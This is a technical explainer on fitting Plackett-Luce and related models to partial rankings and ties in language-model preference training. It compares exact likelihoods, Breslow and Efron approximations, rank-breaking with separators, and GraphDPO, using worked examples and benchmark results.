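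The rule also relies on Khetan and Oh's assumption that the pattern of comparisons, including which ones are missing, is fixed in advance, so that preferences decide only which response fills which place. This assumption holds when a labeller has to name the best and worst of four responses. It fails when judges decline to rank b and c because the two seem equally good, since their refusal is evidence that the scores are close. The exact likelihood therefore represents missing comparisons accurately but discards part of the information in a real tie.

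### How hard is the sum?

Counting linear extensions is *#P-complete*, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast method for doing this. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, credit the result to Brightwell and Winkler (1991) and put the practical limit for exact counting at about 40 items.

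Computing the likelihood of an arbitrary partial order is at least as hard as counting its linear extensions. When all $K$ scores are equal, every total order has probability $1/K!$, so the likelihood is the number of linear extensions divided by $K!$.

For ordered classes of sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$, the number of linear extensions is easy to compute, since it is $n_1!\,n_2!\cdots$, but the sum has one term for each extension. Twenty answers to an arithmetic problem, ten of them right, have 10! × 10! linear extensions, or about 13 trillion.

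Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, show how to avoid most of this work. The order within the bottom class drops out, and each higher class needs comparing only with everything below it. That leaves 10! terms, about 3.6 million. They then replace the remaining sum with an integral. The Plackett-Luce model is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and sorting the results. One class $A$ ranks above everything in $B$ when its lowest noisy score is higher than the highest in $B$, which has probability

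$$P(A \text{ above } B) = \int_0^1 \prod_{i \in A}\left(1 - u^{\lambda_i/\Lambda_B}\right) du,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of response $i$ and $\Lambda_B$ is the total strength of $B$. In the running example, b and c rank above d with probability $\int_0^1 (1-u^2)^2\,du$ = 8/15, and a ranks above all three with probability 4/9. The product is 32/135, as before. A computer can approximate the integral numerically, and the cost at a fixed accuracy grows with the cube of the class size instead of its factorial.

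### Training a language model on the exact sum

Lists of responses from language models are usually short enough to compute the likelihood exactly. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) train models on the exact likelihood with a method called POLPO. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and runs several tests on each response. One response beats another under the same rule as for the programs P, Q and R. The strengths come from DPO scores.

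Yamashita and colleagues calculate the sum by working through sets of responses. This is possible because, in the Plackett-Luce model, the chance of each response coming next depends only on which responses remain, whatever order the earlier ones came in. We can start with the smallest sets and reuse the results. In the running example, c beats d with probability 2/3, and so does b. The set b, c, d therefore comes out in an allowed order with probability

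$$\frac{2}{5}\times\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{5}\times\frac{2}{3} = \frac{8}{15}.$$

A set of eight responses has 256 subsets but 40,320 total orders. In the coding experiments, which used eight responses per prompt, computing this loss added less than 0.1 per cent to the training time. Twenty responses have about a million subsets and thirty have about a billion, so the hardness result matters for long lists but has little effect at the lengths developers normally use.

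Yamashita and colleagues first tested POLPO on a version of FizzBuzz, a programming exercise in which the program must return "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. A small policy filled in three rules of a fixed program, and each of 60 inputs served as a test. They compared POLPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards each response relative to others for the same prompt.

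POLPO reached a 90 per cent chance of writing a fully correct program in all 15 runs (five for each of three pairs of numbers), after about 100,000 sampled programs on average. GRPO never reached that level within 512,000 programs when only fully correct programs earned a reward, but it did in seven of the 15 runs when the reward was the share of tests passed.

The failures show that a policy can have a high pass rate and still almost always fail on a particular input. With the numbers 3 and 11, the GRPO policy trained on pass rates passed 98 per cent of tests on average at one point, but had only a 0.03 per cent chance of handling the input 33, a multiple of both. POLPO's chance was 99.28 per cent. A version that kept POLPO's likelihood but ranked programs by pass rate was slower on two of the pairs and failed in two of five runs on the other, so some of POLPO's advantage comes from leaving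 conflicting programs unordered.

On MBPP and APPS, two sets of practical programming problems, POLPO also produced fully correct programs more often than training on a single reward did, though the APPS results come from one training run. Graph-based objectives such as GraphDPO use a surrogate loss instead of the exact sum.

### Cases with short formulas

The likelihood of some partial orders has a simple formula, however long the list is. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) describes three kinds of such orders, and the running example illustrates each.

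| What the judge reports | Linear extensions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a is the best of all four | 6 | 4/9 = 0.444 |
| a is best and b second, the rest unranked | 2 | 4/9 × 2/5 = 0.178 |
| b is the best of b, c and d | 8 | 2/5 = 0.400 |
| a beats b and b beats d, c not shown | 4 | 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.381 |

The likelihood of a *top-k list* is the product of the first $k$ Plackett-Luce factors. The likelihood of a *choice* from a set is a single factor, the winner's strength divided by the total strength of the set. For a ranking of only some of the responses, the ordinary formula applies to those responses alone, because under Plackett-Luce the responses nobody saw don't affect the probability of how the others are ordered.

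Developers need to record which responses the judge saw, because the likelihood depends on it. The label "a first, b second" has probability 0.178 if the judge also saw c and d and ranked them below both, but if the judge never saw c and d, the label is an ordinary comparison with probability 2/3.

The short formulas also depend on building the ranking from the top. Suppose a judge reports only that d is the worst of the four. The other three could come in any of six orders, so the likelihood is a sum of six terms, 0.508 in total, rather than a single fraction. Khetan and Oh point out that, in general, a report of which item came in place $p$ requires a sum over $(p-1)!$ orders. A question about the best response is therefore easier to train on than a question about the worst.

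Language-model developers already use the choice formula. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, applies it to the DPO scores of one good response and several bad ones.

### Ranked-choice alignment

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) presents Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, a general method for training on such data. It takes any model of how people choose from a set, replaces the model's rewards with DPO scores and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. Tang and Feng try it with two choice models, using either the single best response or a top-k list.

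The first is the multinomial logit model, which gives the Plackett-Luce formulas above. The second, Mallows-RMJ, uses only the order of the responses. It assumes a central ranking, and the chance of choosing a response is multiplied by $\phi$ for each response in the set that ranks above it. With four responses and $\phi$ = 1/2, the chances are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. Since the central ranking is strict, this model cannot make b and c equally likely, and one of them must be chosen twice as often as the other.

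For a single best choice $y_w$ from a set $S$, the Mallows-RMJ loss is

$$-\log \phi(x) \sum_{y_i \in S,\, i \neq w} \sigma(s_i - s_w).$$

The sum is a smooth count of the responses that the policy wrongly scores above the winner. Tang and Feng estimate $\phi$ for each prompt from the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, so prompts with a clearer preference get more weight.

Mallows-RMJ weights each pair's correction by $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which peaks at 1/4 when the two scores are equal and shrinks towards zero when the policy strongly prefers the response labelled worse, whereas DPO's weight rises towards 1 in that case. A wrong label on a clear pair therefore does less damage than under DPO, but an arbitrary order for two tied responses gets the largest correction.

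To build the training data, Tang and Feng sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They kept the best response or the best few in order, and treated the others as unranked. For pairwise training, they used the best and worst responses. The results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks that compare a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

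| Objective | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 41.24% | 40.24% | 32.6% |
| Multinomial logit, best of five | 41.33% | 48.08% | 35.6% |
| Multinomial logit, top two of five | 40.12% | 47.69% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best against worst | 39.33% | 48.71% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 39.19% | 51.17% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 41.95% | 53.01% | 37.2% |

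With choices from five responses, the multinomial logit model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was almost 8 points higher than DPO's. But the gain disappears when the score is adjusted for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. Mallows-RMJ did about as well with only two responses, so the shape of the loss mattered at least as much as the richer data.

Tang and Feng conclude that top-two lists generally work better than single choices. That holds for Mallows-RMJ, but with multinomial logit, top-two lists did slightly worse than single choices on both AlpacaEval measures. Longer Mallows-RMJ lists brought no further improvement. The AlpacaEval win rate was 52.6 per cent for the top three and 51.1 per cent for the top four, with standard errors of about 1.7 points.

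The choice of judge also affects the result. When GPT-5-mini judged the Arena-Hard answers, DPO won 25.9 per cent of comparisons, Mallows-RMJ with the top two won 25.8 per cent, and its pairwise version won 27.4 per cent. The partial lists all came from complete reward-model rankings, so the experiments give little evidence about lists that people leave incomplete because some responses are tied or hard to compare.

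### Breslow's and Efron's approximations

Medical statisticians encountered the same sum decades earlier. In the Cox model of survival times, each patient has a strength, and a patient's chance of being the next to die is their strength divided by the total strength of everyone still alive. This has the same form as Plackett-Luce, with the first death in place of the best response. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) makes the connection to DPO explicit. Hospitals often record only the date of death, so two patients who died on the same day appear tied although one died first.

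Two approximations from the 1970s avoid summing over the hidden orders. Let $T$ be the group of $n$ tied responses, $\Lambda_T$ their total strength, and $W$ the total strength of the tied responses and everything below them. With a factor of $n!$ for the number of possible orders, the probabilities are

$$\text{Breslow: } \; n!\,\frac{\prod_{i\in T}\lambda_i}{W^n}, \qquad \text{Efron: } \; n!\,\frac{\prod_{i\in T}\lambda_i}{\prod_{l=0}^{n-1}\left(W - \frac{l}{n}\Lambda_T\right)}.$$

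Norman Breslow's version never removes a chosen response, so the denominator stays too large. Bradley Efron's version subtracts the group's average strength from it after each choice. The table gives the probability that b and c both rank above d, whose strength is 1.

| Method | b and c have strengths 2 and 2 | b and c have strengths 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 0.533 | 0.467 |
| Efron | 0.533 | 0.381 |
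| Breslow | 0.320 | 0.222 |

Efron's formula is exact when the tied responses are equally strong, because it then doesn't matter which one is removed first. Breslow's formula changes the gradient as well as the probability. In the running example, it gives b and c a gradient of +0.022 each, which slightly lowers their scores, whereas the exact likelihood raises them.

Both formulas also pull tied scores together. For a tied pair with nothing below it, each formula is equivalent, up to a constant, to adding the pair to the data twice, once with each response as the winner. This may suit developers who want ties to count as evidence of equality, but it is undesirable if the two responses are incomparable.

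In *Mult-DPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026) use Breslow's form, under another name, to train language models to recommend products from data in which users liked several items and ignored others. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the Breslow expression above, computed with DPO scores. They prove that it is never smaller than the exact loss and that the gap is at most $(n-1)\log(1 + \Lambda_T/\Lambda_B)$, where $\Lambda_B$ is the total strength of the ignored items. They also extend the loss to several ordered classes, such as star ratings.

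The bound is tight when few items are good and loose when most are. For example, if two of twenty equally strong answers to an arithmetic problem are right, the gradient pushing down each wrong answer is 0.103 under the exact loss and 0.100 under Breslow's form. If eighteen are right, the gradients are 2.10 and 0.90. The gap can also widen as training succeeds, because the good answers gain strength relative to the bad ones.

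Zhu and colleagues report better recommendations with this lower bound than with other DPO-based losses. However, Ma and colleagues found that the same bound did much worse than their integral. They trained small neural networks to tag documents, with every relevant tag ranked above every irrelevant one. On a dataset with about 19 relevant tags per document, 63.0 per cent of the top five tags were relevant with the integral, 57.0 per cent with a pairwise loss and 44.9 per cent with the lower bound. On another, with about five relevant tags per document, the pairwise loss did as well as the integral and the lower bound again came last.

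These were not language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But for a typical list of four to eight responses, the exact sum takes so little compute that there is not much reason to accept Breslow's error. Efron's correction does not seem to have been tried in language-model training.

### Sampling the hidden orders

For long lists with an irregular partial order, developers could sample linear extensions and train on each one as a complete ranking. The exact gradient is an average over linear extensions, weighted by their current Plackett-Luce probabilities, so sampling extensions in proportion to those probabilities gives the right gradient on average.

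Sampling every linear extension equally often gives a different objective from the exact likelihood. With strengths of 4 for b, 1 for c and 1 for d, the order b, c, d is 2.5 times as likely as c, b, d, so the exact gradient gives it 2.5 times the weight. Random tie-breaking gives both orders the same weight, which pulls the strengths of b and c together, as counting half a win for each would. It therefore trains the model to treat b and c as equal, even when the developer only means to leave their order open.

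Statisticians have combined sampling with *mixtures* of Plackett-Luce models, in which each group of judges has its own set of item strengths. Mixtures help when judges disagree because they value different things, but partial data may not be enough to separate the groups, just as an even split of votes is not enough to tell whether judges are divided or indifferent.

Zhao and Xia prove that with two groups of judges, neither pairwise comparisons alone nor top-two lists alone can determine the strengths. Top-three lists can, and so can top-two lists combined with pairwise comparisons. They estimate the strengths by choosing values for which the model's predicted frequencies of selected partial orders match those in the data. Their method ran much faster than an earlier one that alternated between estimating the missing information and refitting the model.

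Their estimators fit a fixed set of items and don't use a language model. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits Plackett-Luce mixtures with language models by alternating between estimating the probability that each ranking came from each group and updating the groups' scores. Every group needs its own score for every response, so it estimates most scores from the model's output on one nearby response instead of running the model each time.

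### Ties as outcomes and partial orders as unknowns

The methods so far treat a tie as a hidden order. The Davidson-Luce model, developed by the statisticians David Firth, Ioannis Kosmidis and Heather Turner, instead treats a tie as a possible result in its own right. It extends Davidson's model from pairs to lists. At each stage, either a single response or a tied group takes the next place. A group's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its members' strengths times a constant that depends on the group's size. These constants control how common ties are. The R package PlackettLuce fits a model of this kind.

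Suppose at most two responses can tie in the running example, and set the constant for pairs to 2, so that two equal responses tie half the time. The model gives the judges' verdict a probability of 0.032. This isn't comparable with 0.237, because the probability is now spread over 66 possible rankings, including those with ties, instead of 24. The same constant makes a tie for first place among the four responses 74 per cent likely, since any of six pairs could tie. A value fitted to pairwise votes would therefore predict far too many ties in longer lists, unless judges really do tie responses that often.

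Chen and colleagues' DPO-D is the two-response case of this model with DPO scores. The full version also depends only on score differences, so the DPO algebra would apply to it, but no published language model seems to have been trained this way.

Li and colleagues study the reverse problem, in which the judges' true preferences form a partial order and the data consists of the complete lists that judges produce from it. Each item has several hidden scores, and one item beats another only if it scores higher on all of them, much as a response might have to win on both helpfulness and harmlessness. With a single hidden score per item, the model reduces to Plackett-Luce.

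In the simplest version, a judge picks one of the linear extensions at random. If the true order puts a above b and c, and both above d, then a, b, c, d and a, c, b, d each appear half the time and no other list is possible. More realistic versions allow for errors. If b and c swap places from list to list in a dataset while a always comes first, that is evidence that b and c have no fixed order.

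Li and colleagues' data includes records of the steps taken by language-model agents, where some steps must come before others and the rest can happen in any order. They use the model to analyse these records, not to train the agents. Small changes in the hidden scores leave the partial order unchanged until two items swap places, so the likelihood has no useful gradient, and training a policy with it would need another technique. Instead of using gradients, Li and colleagues search over possible partial orders by random sampling.

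## What is lost when an order is split into pairs?

Most developers split each ranking into comparisons of two responses and train on those as if a different judge had made each one, rather than computing the likelihood of the whole order. Statisticians call this splitting *rank-breaking*. For some kinds of order, it makes the estimated strengths only slightly less precise, but for others it makes them wrong, however much data the developer collects.

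### All pairs, or only the best and the worst

When nine responses are ranked, each appears in eight pairs, so a single pass over shuffled pairs could update the model on the same text eight times. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives this as the reason shuffled pairs had caused overfitting. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead put all the pairs from each prompt's ranking in one batch and averaged their loss.

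When the pairs were in one batch, the model processed each response only once and predicted held-out comparisons much better. A batch of 64 prompts contained up to 2,304 comparisons.

Overlapping pairs also contain less information than the same number of comparisons by separate judges. If nine responses are equally strong and the judges follow the Plackett-Luce model, the 36 pairs from one ranking determine the strengths about as precisely as 11 comparisons by separate judges.

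OpenAI's labelling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but the researchers dropped those ties before training. Some tied responses may not have been equally good. The instructions for the final evaluations asked labellers to mark two responses as tied if they were untruthful or harmful in different ways and it was unclear which would do more harm. Such responses are incomparable, so leaving them out is reasonable.

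In the running example, splitting keeps the five pairs with a winner and drops the tie between b and c. The net gradient on b and c is zero because each one's defeat by a cancels its win over d, so their scores stay equal without an invented order between them.

Many developers keep only the best and the worst response, which here leaves one pair, a over d.

### When more data does not help

An estimator is *consistent* if its error shrinks towards zero as the data grows. Consistency matters because rankings are noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons, so another labeller would often have produced a different ranking.

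Suppose each judge draws a complete ranking from the Plackett-Luce model. Splitting each ranking into all its pairs still gives a consistent estimate, because item a ranks above item b with the Bradley-Terry probability regardless of what else is on the list. The pairs from one ranking are correlated, which makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

Partial rankings are less safe, because the judge's own ranking may then decide which pairs enter the dataset. Suppose judges see only a, b and d, with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and name the worst. Response a comes last in two possible orders, b, d, a and d, b, a, with a total probability of

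$$\frac{2}{7}\times\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{7}\times\frac{1}{3} = \frac{11}{105}.$$

In the same way, b comes last with probability 30/105 and d with probability 64/105.

Each verdict names the worst of three responses, so it produces two pairs, one for each response that beat it. Over many judges, a beats b in 30/105 of the verdicts and b beats a in 11/105, so the recorded odds are 2.73 to 1 when the true odds are 2 to 1. The recorded odds of a over d are 64 to 11, or 5.82 to 1, and those of b over d are 64 to 30, or 2.13 to 1. Fitting Bradley-Terry to these pairs gives a, b and d strengths of 5.82, 2.13 and 1. Collecting more verdicts would not correct the error. Checking the model against its training data would not reveal it either, because the fitted strengths match the recorded odds exactly for every pair.

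The error arises because the dataset compares a with b only when one of them comes last. When a judge ranks a above b, b comes last 43 per cent of the time. When a judge ranks b above a, a comes last only 31 per cent of the time, because the weak response d must also beat it. The dataset therefore omits a larger share of the rankings that put b above a, which makes a, the stronger response, look stronger than it is.

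Naming the best response avoids this problem. Response a comes first with probability 4/7 and b with probability 2/7, so the recorded odds of a over b are the correct 2 to 1. The next table shows what Bradley-Terry learns from different selections of pairs, with unlimited data and equal weights.

| Pairs kept from each ranking of a, b and d | Fitted strengths |
|---|---|
| All three pairs | 4, 2, 1 |
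| One pair chosen at random | 4, 2, 1 |
| The best against each of the others | 4, 2, 1 |
| Each of the others against the worst | 5.82, 2.13, 1 |
| Only the best against the worst | 8, 2.40, 1 |
| Only responses in neighbouring places | 2.92, 1.76, 1 |

Every selection puts the responses in the right order, so a developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses loses nothing from the wrong strengths. But the margins also determine how far a policy moves. If a, b and d are the only possible responses, the reference policy treats them equally and $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy under the correct strengths assigns 57 per cent of the probability to a. This rises to 65 per cent with strengths learned from the worst-response verdicts, and to 70 per cent with those learned from best-against-worst pairs. Raising $\beta$ would offset only part of this, because the margins do not all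 grow by the same proportion. Best-against-worst selection increases the margin between a and d by a half and the margin between b and d by about a quarter.

The order itself can be wrong when a dataset mixes different kinds of question. Suppose another response, e, has a strength of 5, and judges compare it only with d, in pairs. Those comparisons correctly put e at five times the strength of d. If the judges name only the worst of a, b and d, the fitted strength of a is 5.82, so a ranks above e even though e is stronger.

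### Best-and-worst selection

Best-against-worst selection distorts longer lists even more. If judges rank all four responses in the running example and the developer keeps only the top and bottom of each ranking, the recorded odds of a over d are 12.8 to 1, while the true odds are 4 to 1.

The same selection makes the labels more reliable. A direct comparison of a and d gives the wrong winner 20 per cent of the time, but a best-against-worst pair made up of a and d is wrong only 7 per cent of the time. This trade may suit developers who have one noisy ranking per prompt and care more about the direction of each preference than its size.

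Many developers use a fixed reward model to choose the best and worst responses. The model returns the same order every time, so for any one prompt there are no odds to distort. The main loss is then the middle of the list, and discarding it made a large difference in Zhao and colleagues' Mistral experiment.

### Separators and corrected weights

Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, worked out which selections of pairs give consistent estimates under the Plackett-Luce model. As Khetan and Oh restate the rule, if the dataset compares the response in a given place in the ranking with any lower-ranked response, it must compare that response with all lower-ranked ones. Khetan and Oh's method gives all of these comparisons the same weight.

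Comparing the best response with each of the others satisfies the rule. Comparing each response only with the worst breaks it, because the first-ranked response is compared with the last but not with the second. The five pairs in the running example also break the rule, because the second-ranked response is compared with the fourth but not with the third.

When every judge reports a best response, an unordered middle pair and a worst response, splitting the reports into equally weighted pairs distorts the estimated strengths. If the true strengths are 4, 2, 2 and 1, the estimates are 4.51, 2.14, 2.14 and 1. The error is smaller than when judges name only the worst response, but in neither case does more data remove it. Like the exact likelihood, this calculation assumes that the shape of the report is fixed in advance.

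For partial orders in general, Khetan and Oh base their correction on *separators*. A separator is a response that every other response is either above or below, with at least one response below it. Their method has four steps:

1. Find all the separators in the partial order.
2. Keep each separator's comparisons with the responses below it, and discard all other pairs.
3. Give each of these comparisons a weight of $1/(K-p)$, where $K$ is the number of responses and $p$ is the separator's place.
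4. Fit Bradley-Terry to the weighted pairs.

The loss for one partial order is therefore

$$-\sum_{t} \frac{1}{K-p_t} \sum_{i \text{ below } t} \log \sigma(s_t - s_i),$$

where $t$ runs over the separators.

Suppose there are six responses, numbered 1 to 6. Response 1 beats all the others, 2 beats 3, and 4 is incomparable with both 2 and 3. Responses 2, 3 and 4 all beat 5, which beats 6. Ordinary splitting gives 13 pairs. Only 1 and 5 are separators, since 2, 3 and 4 are each incomparable with at least one other response, and 6 beats none. The corrected method keeps the five pairs that 1 wins, each with weight 1/5, and the pair in which 5 beats 6, with weight 1.

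This improves consistency but reduces fidelity, because it discards seven valid preferences, including 2 over 3. In the running example, a is the only separator, so the method keeps the preferences for a over b, c and d and discards those for b and c over d. With many judges, it can still learn that d is weaker than b from how often each comes first. If the prompt has only one order, however, the loss treats b, c and d alike, even though the judges ranked d last.

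The partial order on the three programs has no separator, because P beats Q but R is incomparable with both. A developer who followed the method strictly would therefore discard the prompt. A language model can learn from other prompts what makes a response good, but it will learn why d is worse than b only if those prompts show it. The correction is therefore better suited to surveys in which many people rank the same items than to preference datasets with a single order per prompt.

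### What the weights change

The rule determines which pairs to keep, but the developer chooses how much each separator counts. With weights of $1/(K-p)$, the comparisons for each separator have a total weight of 1. Without these weights, a judge's choice of the best of 128 items counts 127 times as much as a choice between two.

Khetan and Oh simulated a mixture of this kind. In their simulation, 1,024 judges each ranked their top eight from 128 items, and 81,920 others each picked one item from a smaller set. When the smaller set had only two items, equal weights gave about ten times the squared error of the corrected weights, because the judges with long lists outweighed the rest.

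OpenAI divides by the number of pairs, which prevents the same problem between prompts. Within a ranking of nine responses, however, the top response still wins 8 of the 36 pairs and the second-worst wins only one. The corrected weights would give both places equal influence.

In Khetan and Oh's simulations, the corrected method was as accurate for top-*k* lists as the full Plackett-Luce likelihood. It loses more accuracy when judges report only which item is in place $p$. Splitting the order into pairs then replaces the exact likelihood's sum over $(p-1)!$ orders with $K-p$ comparisons, but the squared error can be roughly $p$ times larger.

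Weights cannot compensate when the question put to judges leaves some items without usable comparisons. In another simulation, each judge saw 128 items from a set of 1,024 and ranked only the bottom eight. About 200 of the strongest items never appeared in a usable comparison. The estimates for the weakest 400 improved steadily with more data, but the overall error hardly fell.

A consistent estimator is also only guaranteed to be accurate with large samples. Khetan and Oh found that an inconsistent estimator could have a smaller error when there were few rankings, because its estimates varied less. They also tested the methods on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and used Kendall's τ to measure how well each fitted ranking agreed with the individual ones. With complete rankings, the corrected method and the full likelihood both scored 0.309, and the Borda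 count, which adds up how many items each item beats, scored 0.315. With only each person's top five, the scores were 0.200, 0.217 and 0.295 respectively. The Borda count scored highest both times without assuming the Plackett-Luce model, though none of these methods is designed to maximise Kendall's τ.

### How much precision does splitting a complete ranking cost?

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares OpenAI's all-pairs method with fitting the Plackett-Luce likelihood to the whole ranking. It assumes complete rankings and a reward that is a linear function of fixed features, as if the developer trained only the last layer of the reward model.

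"Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons" proves that fitting a reward to whole rankings and fitting it to the pairs split from them both converge on the true reward, and that using the likelihood of the whole ranking gives the more precise estimate in large samples. Its error bounds for finite samples favor pairs instead, since the bound grows with the length of the list only for the whole-ranking method. The paper attributes this to a loose proof. In simulations with up to 500 rankings of four or nine responses, the whole-ranking method had the smaller error as the sample grew, and its advantage was larger with nine responses.

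We can calculate this advantage when all the responses are equally strong. Splitting rankings into pairs then takes about 6 per cent more rankings to match the precision of the full likelihood with four responses, and 14 per cent more with nine. The extra approaches one third as the list gets longer. A developer with complete rankings of a few responses therefore loses little by using pairs.

A reward model that is accurate on average can still lead to a poor policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated reward gives an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. The problem is poor coverage, because the reward of a response that appears in few comparisons can be badly overestimated. A pessimistic version, which lowers the estimated reward of poorly covered responses, avoids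 this failure. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty for moving away from the original model as a practical form of the same idea. Selecting the best and worst responses makes coverage more uneven, because middling responses rarely enter the dataset.

### The case for splitting

Splitting a complete ranking into pairs also requires weaker assumptions than fitting Plackett-Luce to it. The all-pairs method assumes only that each pair follows the Bradley-Terry model, while Plackett-Luce also assumes that judges build their rankings from the top. Suppose judges work from the bottom, picking the worst response, then the next worst, each with probability inversely proportional to its strength. If the strengths are 4, 2 and 1, every pair still follows Bradley-Terry, so the all-pairs method recovers these strengths, while Plackett-Luce gives about 3.67, 1.85 and 1.

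Asking these judges for the best response biases the result, but asking for the worst does not. The separator method would then correct for a ranking process the judges don't use. Developers rarely know how their judges form a ranking, so when accurate margins matter, they have good reason to prefer complete rankings or pairs chosen before anyone judges them.

Missing comparisons are also easy to handle with pairs. If one labeller compares a with b and another compares c with d, the developer adds two terms to the loss and does not need to guess how a and b compare with c and d. This is safe when the developer chose the pairs without knowing the results. The objection to splitting applies when pairs are missing because of how the judge ranked the responses.

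Splitting an order into pairs is also simple. Developers need only $K$ scores to calculate every pairwise loss for a list of $K$ responses. They can add a separate term for ties or leave out incomparable pairs without changing the rest of the objective.

Pairs derived from another kind of judgement may not match the comparisons people would make directly. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) found a statistically significant difference between people's direct comparisons and pairs derived from their numerical ratings. A developer who converts ratings into pairs can therefore introduce error before choosing a loss.

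## How do graph-based objectives train on a partial order?

*Beyond Pairs*, by Liu and colleagues at Amazon, proposes GraphDPO. Its loss has one term for each response, which compares that response with all the responses ranked below it at once. This approach falls between splitting the order into pairs, which treats the comparisons as unrelated, and computing the exact likelihood, which requires summing over every total order consistent with the partial order.

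### One choice for each response

A developer samples several rollouts for a prompt, grades them and draws a graph. Each response is a node, and an edge runs from a better response to a worse one. The graph must have no cycles, meaning that no path along the edges leads back to its start. Let $D(i)$ be the set of responses that response $i$ beats. With DPO scores, its local loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \in D(i)} e^{s_j}}.$$

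The fraction is the multinomial logit formula that Tang and Feng use for choices from a set. Here it gives the probability that a judge would pick response $i$ over all the responses it beats. A response that beats nothing has a loss of zero, and GraphDPO averages the loss over the responses that beat at least one other.

Two tied responses have no edge between them, so neither appears in the other's local loss. GraphDPO treats incomparable responses in the same way.

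In the running example, a beats the other three responses and has a 4/9 chance of being picked, which gives a loss of 0.811. Responses b and c beat only d, so each has a 2/3 chance of being picked over d and a loss of 0.405. The mean of the three losses is 0.541. Their sum has a gradient of −0.556 on a, −0.111 on each of b and c, and +0.778 on d. The tied responses b and c also have equal gradients under the exact likelihood, at −0.044 each, while d has +0.644. GraphDPO pushes d down harder because b and c each have a separate loss term that includes d.

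With two responses and one winner, the graph has a single edge and the loss is the DPO loss. With a total order, the local choices are the successive stages of the Plackett-Luce model, so their losses add up to the Plackett-Luce loss. The total also equals the exact likelihood loss when the judge names only the best response, or gives a top-*k* list and leaves the rest unordered. When responses are grouped into ranked classes, the GraphDPO loss differs from the exact likelihood loss only if a class above the bottom one contains more than one response.

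### The cost of the calculation

On a general graph, the calculation follows every edge, so its cost grows with the number of edges, written $O(|E|)$. Ranked classes allow a shortcut, because every member of a class beats the same responses. Once the responses are in classes, three passes are enough:

1. Add up the strengths in each class.
2. Starting from the bottom class, keep a running total of the strengths below each class.
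3. For each response, add its own strength to the total below it and compute the local loss.

The cost then grows in proportion to the number of responses, $O(K)$. In practice, the program works with logarithms to avoid very large numbers.

For twenty answers to an arithmetic problem, ten of them right, the shortcut replaces 100 edges with two class totals. But this saves little training time, since running a language model on twenty responses takes far longer than adding 100 numbers. Even the exact likelihood added almost nothing to the training time in Yamashita and colleagues' experiments. Speed is therefore a good reason to choose GraphDPO for long lists, but a weak one at the list lengths Liu and colleagues tested.

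### Eight programs with three pass rates

Liu and colleagues illustrate the graph with eight programs written for one problem in APPS, a set of programming exercises. Two programs pass every test, three pass 60 per cent of the tests and three pass none. This gives three classes and 21 edges: six from the top class to the middle, six from the top to the bottom and nine from the middle to the bottom. This order has 2! × 3! × 3! = 72 linear extensions.

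At the start of training, the policy equals the reference and every strength is 1. Each of the top two programs has a one in seven chance of winning its local choice, and each of the middle three has a one in four chance. The table compares the resulting gradients of the summed losses on each program with those of other objectives.

| Objective | Pass all tests (2 programs) | Pass 60% (3 programs) | Pass none (3 programs) |
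|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO | −0.857 each | −0.464 each | +1.036 each |
| Exact likelihood | −0.804 each | −0.349 each | +0.885 each |
| DPO on all 21 pairs | −3.000 each | −0.500 each | +2.500 each |
| Plackett-Luce, one arbitrary order | −0.875, −0.732 | −0.565, −0.365, −0.115 | +0.218, +0.718, +1.718 |

The arbitrary order distorts the push most in the bottom class. All three programs in that class fail every test, yet the one listed last gets almost eight times the push of the one listed first. The other objectives push programs in the same class equally, and GraphDPO divides the push between the classes in nearly the same proportions as the exact likelihood. DPO on all pairs gives the middle class much less of the push, because each program in it wins three comparisons and loses two.

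Averaging over the responses that beat at least one other also changes how much weight each prompt gets. Suppose a group of eight has only right and wrong answers and all scores are equal. With $w$ wrong answers, the total gradient on the right answers' scores has magnitude $w/(w+1)$. This is 0.875 when only one answer is right and 0.5 when only one is wrong, so GraphDPO initially learns most from problems that the model rarely solves.

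### What the proofs establish

Liu and colleagues prove that a small enough loss puts the responses in the right order. If response $i$ has a local loss of at most $\varepsilon$, then every response $j$ that it beats satisfies

$$s_j \le s_i + \log(e^{\varepsilon} - 1).$$

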